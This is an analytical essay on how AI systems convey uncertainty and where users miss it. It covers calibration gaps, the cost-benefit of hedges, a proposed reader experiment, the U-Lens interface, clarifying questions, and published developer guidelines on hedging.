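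The test was easier than ordinary reading in some ways. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which readers could copy. Readers also had instructions to ignore what they already knew, so they relied on the text more than many users would. Because they had one question to answer, they could search the paragraph for the relevant sentence.

A reader without a question in mind might miss the uncertainty a text expresses. In a published example, a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, six of the seven sentences express belief, doubt or certainty. A reader could make well-calibrated forecasts on every question about Byrne and still not know which sentence to check before repeating the story.

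Band and colleagues found that readers' forecasts covered a wide range, so the low calibration error doesn't come from readers giving every answer the same probability.

Two gaps measure how much information about uncertainty is lost between the model and the reader. The calibration gap is the calibration error of the readers' estimates minus that of the model's confidence on the same answers. The discrimination gap is the AUROC of the model's confidence minus that of the readers' estimates. In the GPT-3.5 results from Steyvers and colleagues, both gaps are 0.16 with the default wording. When the wording matches the model's confidence, the calibration gap shrinks to 0.05 and the discrimination gap to 0.06.

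The gaps can change separately. If a disclaimer made everyone 15 points less sure of every answer, it might close the calibration gap without helping anyone decide which answer to check. Small gaps also don't always mean that readers can tell which answers are right. If the model's own confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, it gives readers little information to miss.

*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on measuring model uncertainty should start from what users need. It reviews 40 methods and criticises researchers for testing on unrepresentative tasks and for considering only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge. Part of the carer's problem is that "reduced kidney function" is ambiguous, and a system gets no credit for pointing that out in a test limited to epistemic uncertainty.

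Devic and colleagues also object to optimising scores that may not reflect how useful a system is. This objection applies even to scores based on readers' estimates. A carer who raises their estimate of the risk from 5% to 30% has a better estimate, but if they still give the dose, the outcome is the same. Automatic scores are still useful during development because they are easy to repeat.

### What a hedge is worth

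The rates published by Sadi and colleagues let us calculate how much a hedge would help a reader who responded to it perfectly. The calculation below combines their figures with assumed costs, and they do not report its result.

1. The models attempted 698 of the complete questions and got 39.1% wrong, which is 273 answers. They attempted 471 of the questions with the subject removed and got 52.0% wrong, which is 245. In total, 518 of 1,169 answers were wrong, or 44.3%.
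2. Hedges appeared on 24.7% of the wrong answers, which is 128, and on 11.1% of the right ones, which is 72. In total, 200 answers had a hedge, or 17.1%.
3. Of the 200 hedged answers, 128 were wrong, or 64%. Of the 969 unhedged answers, 390 were wrong, or 40%.
4. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 1, that checking an answer costs 0.5, and that a check always repairs the error.

| What the reader checks | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Average loss per answer |
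|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 518 | 0.44 |
| Everything | 584.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hedged answers only | 100 | 390 | 0.42 |
| Wrong answers only, after a perfect warning | 259 | 0 | 0.22 |

Without any warning, the reader does best by checking nothing and loses 0.44 per answer. The hedges reduce this loss to 0.42, and a perfect warning would reduce it to 0.22. The hedges therefore achieve about 11% of the reduction that a perfect warning would.

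At other checking costs, the hedges may not help, because they change the choice of whether to check only when the ratio of checking cost to loss, *c*/*L*, is between 0.40 and 0.64. The saving is greatest when *c*/*L* equals the overall error rate of 0.443, where it is 0.171 × (0.64 − 0.443), or about 3.4% of the loss from an error.

The useful range depends on how often the system is wrong, and half of these questions were missing their subject. If a product got only 5% of its answers wrong but hedged right answers and wrong answers as often as this system did, a hedged answer would have a 10.5% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one a 4.3% chance. The hedge would then change the choice when *c*/*L* was between 0.043 and 0.105, which covers some quick checks on moderately important claims. The largest possible saving would be less than 1% of the loss from an error.

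Real readers would gain less because they don't respond perfectly to hedges. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw "I'm not sure" reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. If readers checked at those rates here, the hedge would add a check on 11.1% of the hedged answers. Each added check saves 0.64 − 0.5, or 0.14 on average, so the saving per answer is 0.171 × 0.111 × 0.14, or about 0.003, a ninth of what a perfect reader would save. The two studies used different questions and models, so this figure only illustrates how a weak signal and a weak response together reduce the saving.

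Researchers could measure the value of the warnings directly by comparing the average loss of people who saw them with that of people who didn't. They would have to know which answers were right, record every check, and set costs that resemble those of the real task. Whether a warning has any value can depend on *c*/*L*, so they should report results for several values of that ratio.

### An experiment to find where a warning fails

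A reader who makes a poor decision may have missed the warning, thought it unimportant, or found checking the claim too much trouble, and the decision alone doesn't show which. One possible experiment to separate these explanations would give people the same claims with the same doubts, and vary only whether and where the warning appears.

Participants read 30 answers about invented medicines, each with its own invented leaflet, so they can't rely on prior knowledge. Each answer is about 300 words long and makes six claims, five with a 3% chance of being wrong and one with a 30% chance. The researchers choose the errors at random at those rates, so most of the doubtful claims are right and checking indiscriminately wastes effort.

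Each answer has three versions. In the first, a neutral sentence of the same length replaces the warning. In the second, the warning is buried in the last paragraph, after material on other subjects. In the third, the same warning is prominent, directly after the doubtful claim near the top. Every participant sees ten answers in each version, and the versions rotate so that each answer appears equally often in all three. A fourth version could keep the prominent warning but add "may" to the other five claims, to separate the effect of overusing hedges from the effect of the warning's position.

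After reading an answer, participants choose whether to use it as it stands, check a claim in the leaflet, ask a pharmacist, or leave the question open. They then mark the claim they think is most likely to be wrong and estimate the chance of error for that claim and one other. The choice has to come first, because the other questions would prompt people to look for a warning they had missed. Participants will expect those questions after reading a few answers, so a separate group should only make choices.

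Participants lose 100 points if they act on a wrong claim and 10 if they look a claim up, so *c*/*L* is 0.1. Without a warning, participants know at most that a claim has a 7.5% chance of being wrong on average, which is too low to justify a check. With the warning, only the doubtful claim is worth checking. For some medicines, the warning is that the leaflet doesn't cover the point, so the only useful source is the pharmacist, whom participants can consult for 20 points. These cases test escalation, which earlier experiments rarely recorded.

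The answers to the three questions then point to the step that failed:

| Marks the doubtful claim | Gives it a high risk | Checks it or asks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The reader missed the warning or applied it to another claim |
| Yes | No | No | The wording conveyed too little doubt |
| Yes | Yes | No | The check seemed too much trouble |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The warning worked |

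The experiment would need about 260 independent decisions per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in checking as large as the one Kim and colleagues found. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so 26 people making ten decisions each would be too few.

Language models could act as simulated readers and test the materials before people do. Band and colleagues' results give this some support, since their simulated reader's calibration error on TriviaQA was close to that of people. But that reader often had percentages to work from and a specific question to answer. A language model also processes the whole text, so it is less likely than a hurried carer to miss a warning in the last paragraph. Belem and colleagues found that models' interpretations vary less than people's and depend more on whether the claim is true. Simulated readers are therefore better for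 rejecting a design than for approving one. If a model can't identify the doubtful claim when asked, people will probably struggle too, but a model's success doesn't show that people would notice the warning.

People could check less or more in an experiment than they would in real use. Participants may check less because they risk only losing points, whereas a carer could harm someone. They may check more if they know the study is about AI errors. Paying participants for accuracy helps somewhat, though it had only a small effect in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Checking should also take real effort, such as finding a figure in a long leaflet. In the first experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants only had to select an option. The difference between the buried and prominent versions will probably carry over to real use better than the overall rate of checking, unless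 the stakes are so high that everyone checks.

A single session can't show whether people stop noticing the warning. Linguistic calibration depends on the reader, so a system could become badly calibrated without any change in its text if its users grew used to the warnings and ignored them. A study to test this would have participants return over several weeks. They would learn that a claim was wrong only by checking it or by losing points later, rather than from immediate feedback, as in the Marvin experiments.

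Warnings should also appear about as often as they do in a real product, because people may treat a rare warning differently from one they see all the time. Over the sessions, participants who check will find that seven in ten of the claims with warnings are right, and some may conclude that the warnings are false alarms. If they then check less, they will lose points on average, because a 30% risk of losing 100 points is worse than the 10 points deducted for a check.

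## Ways of stating uncertainty that users can act on

A developer who knows where a warning fails can try rewriting it. If carers overlook the doubt about the 40 mg limit, the developer can move it or attach it to the number. If they notice the doubt but do nothing, naming a source they can check may help. The table compares seven options.

| Option | What it tells the reader | What it costs | Tested on readers or only proposed |
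|---|---|---|---|
| A number beside the word | How large the risk is | The system needs a reliable estimate | Tested, mostly for how people understand it |
| A doubt attached to the claim it concerns | Which claim to check | Unmarked claims may look safer than they are | Tested, with mixed results |
| The decisive doubt placed first | That the answer depends on something unsettled | The reader waits longer for the answer | Proposed; Kim and colleagues compared opening hedges only with no hedges |
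| The reason for the doubt | What kind of mistake is likely | More to read, and the reason may be wrong | Tested together with other features |
| A named check or person | What to do next | The source has to exist and cover the point | Tested as a button, and together with other features |
| A clarifying question | What the answer depends on | An extra exchange | Tested for questions about preferences |
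| A refusal to answer | That the system can't settle the question | The reader loses some right answers | Proposed; *AbstentionBench* tests models, not readers |

A number is useful only if the reader knows what it measures. Printed numerical ranges helped readers understand the IPCC's terms for uncertainty. But when Warren and colleagues tested percentages alone, these hardly changed how accurate a chatbot's answer seemed, and their interviewees disagreed about what such figures meant. "There is about a 3 in 10 chance that this limit is wrong" is clearer than "70% confident" because it specifies what the number refers to.

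Marking the uncertain parts of an answer helped people in one experiment but not in another. Red marks on single words made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. U-Lens, a system that marks claims as well as words and explains what may be wrong with them, directed people towards real errors.

### Rewriting an overhedged answer

In this constructed example, the carer has again asked for the daily limit with reduced kidney function. The system is sure that the limit is below the usual 80 mg, and it is 70% confident that the figure is 40 mg. It writes:

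> Quastrolin can be taken with food and might cause drowsiness in some people. The maximum for adults is generally considered to be around 80 mg a day. With reduced kidney function, the limit could be lower, perhaps around 40 mg, although this may vary. It is advisable to consult a healthcare professional before making any decisions about medication.

Five changes make the answer easier to act on.

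1. **Remove the hedges from claims the system is sure of.** The opening becomes "Take quastrolin with food. It makes some people drowsy. The adult maximum is 80 mg a day." The word "some" stays, because it describes patients and not the system's doubt. The remaining hedges now all concern the kidney limit.
2. **Separate the sure part of the doubtful sentence from the unsure part.** "Could possibly be lower" casts doubt on something the system knows. "The limit is lower, probably 40 mg a day" puts a single hedge on the figure.
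3. **Give the size of the doubt, the reason and the alternative.** The sentence now continues "(about a 7 in 10 chance), but my sources disagree on where severe impairment begins, and it may be 20 mg". The carer learns that a mistake here could mean giving twice the limit.
4. **Replace the disclaimer with a check.** "Consult a healthcare professional" becomes the kidney-dosing table in the leaflet, with a pharmacist for a carer who doesn't know how severe the impairment is.
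5. **Put the check first and cut what nobody asked about.** A carer who reads only one sentence should read the one that prevents a wrong dose. The food, the drowsiness and the general maximum can go.

The result is:

> Check the kidney-dosing table in the leaflet before giving quastrolin. The limit with reduced kidney function is probably 40 mg a day (about a 7 in 10 chance), but my sources disagree on where severe impairment begins, and the limit may be 20 mg. If you don't know how severe the impairment is, ask a pharmacist.

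This version has 55 words and the original has 60. It requires information the system may not have. If the system has no reliable estimate of its confidence, it should leave out the number. If it doesn't know why it is unsure, it should leave out the reason, because an invented one could send the carer to the wrong place. The rewrite is a proposal that the experiment outlined in the previous section could test.

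### U-Lens

Mei and colleagues built U-Lens to help people handle doubts in long answers. It marks doubtful passages, ranks them, explains each doubt and suggests what to do about it.

The design came from the formative study in which 12 people thought aloud while reading. Each read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Most people in a pilot had heard of the topics but knew few details about them.

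The readers doubted single words, sentences and whole passages. They also questioned how facts fit together, within a sentence or between sentences. One reader asked why a text described something as observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Hedging either date would not have expressed that doubt, which was about how the two dates fit together.

Exact dates, names and numbers often made readers suspicious, as did vague wording and sentences packed with detail. Readers did not want to resolve every doubt, and ignored some that seemed unimportant or hard to check. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they preferred to have the model rewrite or summarise it, compare it with another model's answer, or give up on it. They wanted to see the most doubtful parts first, with explanations available on request. One reader suggested starting with the parts in which the model's confidence was below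 30% or 40%.

U-Lens turns these findings into a procedure:

1. Qwen3-8B writes an answer, and the system records signals from the writing process, such as token probabilities.
2. Grammar rules and language models pick out words, sentences and longer passages that might need checking, along with relations between facts.
3. For the words, sentences and passages, a statistical model estimates the probability that the evidence supports them. One minus that probability is the priority score.
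4. For a relation, a language model has to quote at least two pieces of text that seem to conflict. Its confidence that they form a plausible conflict sets the priority.
5. A panel beside the answer lists the items from highest to lowest priority. Users can hide those below a threshold and adjust the explanations to how well they know the topic.
6. Selecting an item opens a card that describes what may be wrong, what evidence would help, and what to do next. The card suggests a web search for a checkable fact, for example, or a follow-up question for ambiguous wording.

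In symbols, the priority score in step 3 is

*S* = 1 − σ(β₀ + **β** · **x** + γ)

where **x** is the set of signals, **β** holds their weights, β₀ is a constant and γ depends on the type of text. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers built and tested this model on 7,059 items from 150 answers, which GPT-5.4 had labelled as supported or not after searching the web.

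The score is better for ranking than for deciding whether a check is worthwhile. The training balanced supported and unsupported items regardless of how common each was, so a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance of error, and a reader can't compare it directly with *c*/*L*. The scores for relations appear in the same list but measure something different.

In the evaluation, 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, imagined preparing background material for a teammate. Each worked on two answers, one with U-Lens and one with an interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both interfaces used the same statistical model. Participants had to make exactly five checks on each answer. For each check, they could open a Wikipedia page, ask another model, ask the original model, postpone judgment, or reject the item based on their own knowledge.

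| Measure | U-Lens | Confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgments after a check | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, from 0 to 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 5.56 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check. It did less to help them judge whether the items they checked were correct, since they misjudged more than a quarter of them, even though about 97% contained an error.

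Better targeting should still have helped people find more errors. If they judged true and false items equally well, they recognised about 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens and 2 with the labels. These figures are estimates, because Mei and colleagues do not report them.

Participants followed the system's main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks. The card could also help them carry out a different action, and 10 of the 18 participants said it helped them phrase a question or know what to look for on a web page. After choosing an action, participants took an average of 159 seconds to save a judgment with the card, compared with 211 seconds with the labels.

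The comparison tests the whole package, so it can't show how much the reasons or suggested checks contributed. The ranking may account for most of the benefit, because 16 participants said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to start. A simple ranked list of doubtful claims might achieve much of the same benefit with less text, and eight participants found the explanations too long or repetitive.

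The sample of 18 people is also small, and some of the results may cover only 16 of them. An average of 1.75 wasted checks is possible for 16 people but not for 18, because each person made a whole number of checks. Several other averages also fit 16 people, while the questionnaire averages fit 18.

The texts suited a system that looks for errors because they came from a small model and the researchers avoided nearly flawless answers. In an answer with one error among dozens of claims, far more of the marked passages would be correct. U-Lens also needs signals from inside the model, which many commercial services hide.

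### Asking before answering

A clarifying question can remove a doubt before the system writes an answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 180 people that it can also make people less careful with the answer.

Each participant handled three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each decision had three firm requirements and left three preferences open. The assistant asked half of the participants about two preferences before answering, and answered the rest immediately. The researchers wrote the answers in advance, so that each participant got one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, someone who said they wanted to install the lock themselves might get one they could install, but that would arrive after two weeks when the deadline was one week.

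People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61% without questions, and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. The questions therefore raised acceptance by similar amounts for correct and faulty answers. Some of the increase for correct answers was justified, because those answers fitted people's preferences better.

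The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on one of those topics, compared with 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. They also described the mistake less often in their requests for changes (23% compared with 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed the reply. But paragraphs on those topics always matched people's stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate that feeling from the appeal of a personalised answer.

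People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant did not differ detectably. A survey that measured only trust could therefore miss that they saw less need to double-check.

These questions were about preferences, not facts the model was uncertain about. The question "Is the impairment moderate or severe?" is different because the carer's answer can change which dose is right. But the danger may be similar, since a carer who answers "moderate" and then reads "40 mg" may feel that the matter is settled, even if the system's sources still give different cutoffs. The system should restate any uncertainty that remains after the carer answers.

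The faults were also visible to anyone who compared the answer with the list of requirements. Factual errors are probably harder to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published rules that cover many of these choices. Some rules are about whether and how an AI system hedges, while others are about what the reader ends up believing or doing.

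Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* deals mostly with whether Claude expresses uncertainty and how it words it. Anthropic asks for faithfulness, meaning that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The warnings against needless caveats and deliberate vagueness should reduce blanket hedging. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to ask more clarifying questions than necessary in simple agentic tasks. An answer could follow all of these rules and still leave its one important doubt until the last paragraph.

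Under two of Anthropic's other rules on honesty, Claude should volunteer information that the user would want, and it should not try to create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis. A confident summary followed by a buried doubt could create a false impression. To apply the second rule to that case, Claude would have to predict what a hurried reader will take from the text.

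The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, taking into account how unsure the model is and how much harm a mistake could cause. This resembles the rule that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, but it leaves out *c*, the effort of checking.

The more detailed guidance in that version is mostly about wording. Models should use conversational phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that readers attach different numbers to the same phrase and that models use different phrases at nearly the same level of confidence. When a doubt applies to much of an answer, the guidance allows the model to put a qualifier near the relevant part or at the end, where readers are most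 likely to miss it.

Some of OpenAI's examples are better guides than the phrases. If a user asks for an MD5 hash (a string of characters computed from a text) that the model hasn't memorised, the model should say it isn't sure and recommend the command that computes the hash. If a photograph of a pill bottle is too blurry to read, the model should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the user means the city in New York and state that assumption so that the user can correct it.

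The same version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone can't tell a model when to refuse, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Suppose the values are 1, 0.9, 0, −1 and −3. Hedging is then better than a plain answer when

0.9 × (1 − *p*) − *p* > (1 − *p*) − 3 × *p*

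which is true when *p* is above about 5%. It is better than refusing as long as 0.9 × (1 − *p*) exceeds *p*, which is true when *p* is below about 47%. The 40 mg figure, with *p* at 30%, would call for a hedge.

The result changes when a wrong dose would be dangerous. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −10, because some readers give the dose anyway, refusing is better than hedging once *p* exceeds about 8%. The system could then write, "I don't have a reliable limit. Use the kidney-dosing table in the leaflet." The carer loses little, because they should check the leaflet anyway, and they can do so without an unreliable number in mind. If carers reliably checked the leaflet after reading a hedged answer, a wrong one would do much less harm, and the case for refusing would be weaker.

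OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update to these rules on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models. The note does not describe what the new section requires.

The same notes show commercial pressure to give fewer warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback. The announcement gives no figures to show whether caveats were removed more often from right answers, which makes the remaining caveats more informative, or from wrong answers, which hides errors.

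Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models follow them. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. That score covers all the parts of the document that concern text, so it is a poor measure of how well the models follow the rules on uncertainty. Grading answers against the rules also can't show whether readers did anything differently.

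### Objections to specific warnings

A figure such as "7 in 10" can sound more exact than the system's knowledge, and for some models that is reason enough not to show one. Claude Sonnet 4's stated percentages, for example, separated right from wrong answers no better than chance on SimpleQA, so showing them to users would mislead. When the estimate is roughly right, it only has to be precise enough for the decision. If the true chance of error is anywhere from 20% to 40%, "about 3 in 10" can mislead only readers whose *c*/*L* falls in that range. The carer should open the leaflet whether the chance is 20% or 40%. Words such as "probably" avoid false precision, but each reader has to guess what number they stand for.

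Giving a reason, a number and a source for every claim has the drawback of making answers longer. U-Lens participants still finished sooner, although they had more to read. Roughly two thirds of the time they saved came after they had chosen how to check an item. A system can also hide explanations until someone asks for them, as several people in the formative study wanted. In ordinary text, cutting empty hedges makes room for one useful warning, as the rewritten answer shows.

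Many users want a plain answer, and for many questions they should get one. Warning that a film's release date may be wrong wastes the user's attention if nothing depends on the date. People in Kim and colleagues' study were also less willing to use a system that kept opening with "I'm not sure". But someone who asks for a plain answer may not know that the answer is doubtful. Most people in Warren and colleagues' survey thought it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in its health advice. Developers can respect both wishes by designing systems to state high-confidence claims plainly and hedge only when the doubt could change what the user does.

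The hardest objection to answer is that marking some claims as uncertain encourages users to trust the rest. Some U-Lens participants noticed this in themselves. One said there was "no way" they would check a sentence the system hadn't marked, and another admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully. Since models leave most of their wrong answers unhedged, users could miss many errors this way.

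Better marking would reduce the problem but not remove it. A system can also tell users how often unmarked claims are wrong. In the earlier example of a selective system, one unhedged answer in ten was wrong, and a reader who knows that rate can still decide to check an important answer. This warning is also general, but unlike "AI can make mistakes" it gives a rate that people can weigh against the effort of checking.

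Zheng and colleagues propose showing which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They caution that marking a topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to look at it. They also suggest that the system run extra checks on the topics it has asked about, because users examine those least. Neither idea was part of their experiment. For a dose, a simpler safeguard is for the developer to have the system recommend the leaflet every time, whether or not it has marked the figure as doubtful.
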